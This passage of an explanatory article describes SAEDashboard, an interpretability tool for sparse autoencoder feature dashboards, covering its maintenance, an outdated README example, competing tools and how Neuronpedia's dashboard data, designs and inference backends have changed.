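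After someone pushed a change to the project's main branch, a script on GitHub's servers built the package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The upload record identifies the repository and the exact version of the code, but not the person behind the change.

Johnny Lin and David Chanin are both plausible maintainers of SAEDashboard. Lin wrote the original Neuronpedia runner, and Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) lists him as the site's primary contributor. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes Chanin as the active developer of SAELens, but that is a separate project, so his work on it doesn't prove that he works on SAEDashboard. In July 2026, Neuronpedia thanked Chanin and four community members for their work on SAELens, and Michael Hanna for maintaining a library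 that draws attribution graphs. It thanked nobody for SAEDashboard, perhaps because the library needed little work that summer.

The original sae_vis also still gets some maintenance. McDougall accepts code from other people and uploaded version 0.3.7 in October 2025 or later, judging again by the Python version. But McDougall removed automatic type-checking in version 0.3.3 and the tests in 0.3.6, although the instructions for contributors still include running both. Decode Research still requires both for changes to SAEDashboard, which makes the fork safer to build on.

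### An example that has fallen behind

The quick-start example in SAEDashboard's README uses an older form of SAELens code, in which `SAE.from_pretrained` returns three values: the SAE, its configuration and a record of how often its features fire. Since SAELens version 6, the function has returned only the SAE. According to SAELens' migration guide, the old form should still work but gives a warning.

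Another line in the example could fail because it looks up the hook point under sae.cfg.hook_name. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) records that in October 2025 the developers corrected their own notebooks, which looked for a different setting in sae.cfg instead of sae.cfg.metadata. If the hook name has also moved, SAEDashboard's example will stop with an error. The user could fix it by typing in the name, blocks.6.hook_resid_pre, which the example already uses as the SAE's ID. Anyone with an older version of SAELens wouldn't have either problem.

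### Running the library

Few papers or outside projects mention SAEDashboard by name, even though Decode Research supplies a citation and asks users to cite sae_vis as well. Mentions are a poor measure of use, because a researcher who generates an HTML page to check a newly trained SAE has little reason to name the software in a paper. SAELens' tutorials have also used the library since July 2024, so people may run it without having chosen it.

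One competitor, *Tiny Activation Dashboard* (2024), does name SAEDashboard. Clément Dumas (Butanium on GitHub) wrote the competitor after trying to add crosscoders to existing dashboard tools. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns a single set of features from several sources, such as a base model and its chat-tuned version. Dumas considers SAEDashboard more complete and sae_vis simpler, but he found the existing tools "very hard to hack on".

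Dumas's live dashboard can display features from an SAE, a crosscoder or something new, because the user supplies the activations. The user writes a function that takes a text and some feature numbers and returns a table of activations, with one row per token and one column per feature. The dashboard colours the text from this table. SAEDashboard computes the activations itself, so it needs code for each type of model it loads. For CLTs, Decode Research had to add a separate mode with its own file format.

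In return, SAEDashboard offers more than Dumas's tool, which highlights tokens, shows details on hover and saves the result as HTML. Dumas lists no logit or correlation tables among its features. The tool can read a large set of examples from a database, but the user has to fill that database beforehand, whereas SAEDashboard's runner does that work for the user.

Dumas jokingly calls this verdict a "non-biased-at-all opinion". It is one developer's view, and the project had only 14 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in September 2025. Still, the complaint is consistent with the library's history, since it was built around ordinary SAEs and gained support for other types later.

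### Reading the dashboards

Many more researchers probably see this kind of dashboard on Neuronpedia, without installing anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), whose authors include Bloom and Curt Tigges, is an example of how a paper can use these pages. The researchers compared two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features. They measured the cosine similarity between feature directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

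Many features in the larger SAE had a close match in the smaller one. For one such pair, the paper reproduces the Neuronpedia dashboards, which show both features firing on the same text and promoting similar tokens. It also shows a feature from the larger SAE with no good match, since the nearest features in the smaller one had a similarity of only about 0.3.

A dashboard could illustrate that the second feature was new, but the researchers needed another test to find out whether the smaller SAE had missed something. They found that the smaller SAE rebuilt the model's activations considerably worse when the new feature was active than when it was inactive. The same was true on average across 657 features without a close match, or 43% of the larger SAE. The paper credits Neuronpedia for the dashboards and cites Anthropic's 2023 work for the general method, so a search for "SAEDashboard" would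 miss this kind of use.

Other people build on the site's data. Neuronpedia's November 2025 newsletter announced dashboards for Andy Arditi and Chen's reproduction of research on a "misaligned persona" in language models. The dashboards cover seven layers each of a Llama and a Qwen model. By April 2026, according to Lin and colleagues, Melissa Wessel had made a tool that shows two Neuronpedia features side by side, such as one from a base model and one from its chat-tuned version. Lin and Chanin ask anyone who needs data in bulk to download the site's exports instead of requesting features one at a time.

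### How much data the site holds

When Lin made Neuronpedia's code public in March 2025, the site's public data covered 11 models and contained more than 60 million "latents/features/concepts", 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. These totals aren't a count of SAEDashboard's output. The "concepts", for instance, came from AxBench, a project that offered an alternative to SAE features. Lin's list of remaining work included automating the generation and upload of activation data, with retries after failures.

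Neuronpedia's Gemma 3 features, of which there are at least 64 million, belong to Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's successor to Gemma Scope. They come from SAEs and transcoders for base and chat-tuned models. In late January 2026, Chanin and colleagues expected to finish uploading the dashboards and labels by 14 February.

The amount of text behind some pages had grown. One Neuronpedia page shows a feature with the label "the concept of drift", from an SAE with about 262,000 features for the largest chat-tuned Gemma 3 model. The dashboard draws on 238,145 passages of 512 tokens each, from two collections of chatbot conversations:

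238,145 × 512 = 121,930,240 tokens

That is almost 39 times as much text as in the documented example for Chanin's SAEs. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would fire about 122 times instead of three, which gives a reader far more examples to interpret. The longer passages can also include the relevant context for features that depend on something a few hundred tokens earlier.

With the recommended batch of 128 features, the extra text would increase the activation table from 1.6 GB to about 62 GB. Neuronpedia may have used smaller batches, split the text up or run different software. The page lists the SAE, the text and the label's source, but not the program that produced the dashboard.

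Neuronpedia's more recent SAE releases have been smaller. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed 14 new SAEs with about a million features in total, covering one layer per model in the Gemma 4, Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. So the site was still adding the ordinary SAE dashboards that SAEDashboard was made to generate, but at a small fraction of the scale of Gemma Scope 2.

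### Dashboards that need a different design

In April 2026, Neuronpedia added dashboards for features from LORSA (low-rank sparse attention), a method that breaks a model's attention layers into simpler parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, so users need to see where the information came from as well as the token on which a feature fires. When a user hovers over a token, the dashboard shows the feature's attention pattern, which the standard page can't do.

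Another variant is for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer, in which most weights are zero. Its neurons can have negative activations, which also carry meaning, so the dashboard shows the strongest positive and negative examples side by side, with a separate automatic label for each. One neuron activates most positively on the Python keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted". Lin and colleagues warn that the release still needs full validation.

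In June, Neuronpedia added more than 36,000 dashboards for attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, across 37 models. These follow the design of HeadVis, an Anthropic tool, and don't involve SAEs. Visitors can search for heads by precomputed scores, such as how strongly a head follows repeated sequences. In November, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, 8.6 million neurons for nine models, a much larger scale than its 2023 game, which was also about neurons.

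In May 2026, Lin and Chanin tried labeling SAE features without the text examples that auto-interp normally uses. They used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns activations into text and the other turns the text back into activations. When they gave the first model the direction of an SAE feature, it sometimes produced a reasonable explanation. They did not know why this worked and advised readers to treat the result with great caution. They still found the dashboard examples useful for comparison with the explanations.

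### Has dashboard generation moved elsewhere?

The software that runs the models has also changed. SAEDashboard's README uses TransformerLens, which needs its own version of each model. By January 2026, Neuronpedia was using nnsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internal activity, for several models, including Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B. Dumas was by then contributing to the site through nnterp, which makes it easier to find the same hook point in different models. Chanin and colleagues say this work powers many of the site's "new inference backends", a phrase that suggests live functions more than creating dashboards.

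In August 2026, Lin presented interp-engine for the site's production work. It uses vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, and adds access to 34 standard points inside them. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration of another Neuronpedia tool on the same model, the gain was about sevenfold. The team also compared the engine's output with that of other software on more than 50 models and found errors in some of that software.

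This speed would help with generating dashboards, since the runner has to pass millions of tokens through a model. The new engine would not do the rest of SAEDashboard's work, such as ranking the examples and computing the logit tables. Decode Research could connect SAEDashboard to the engine, replace SAEDashboard or leave it as it is.

Lin and the other newsletter writers announced no such change between January and August 2026. In April, Neuronpedia's README still had instructions for researchers to generate their dashboards with SAEDashboard's neuronpedia-runner.
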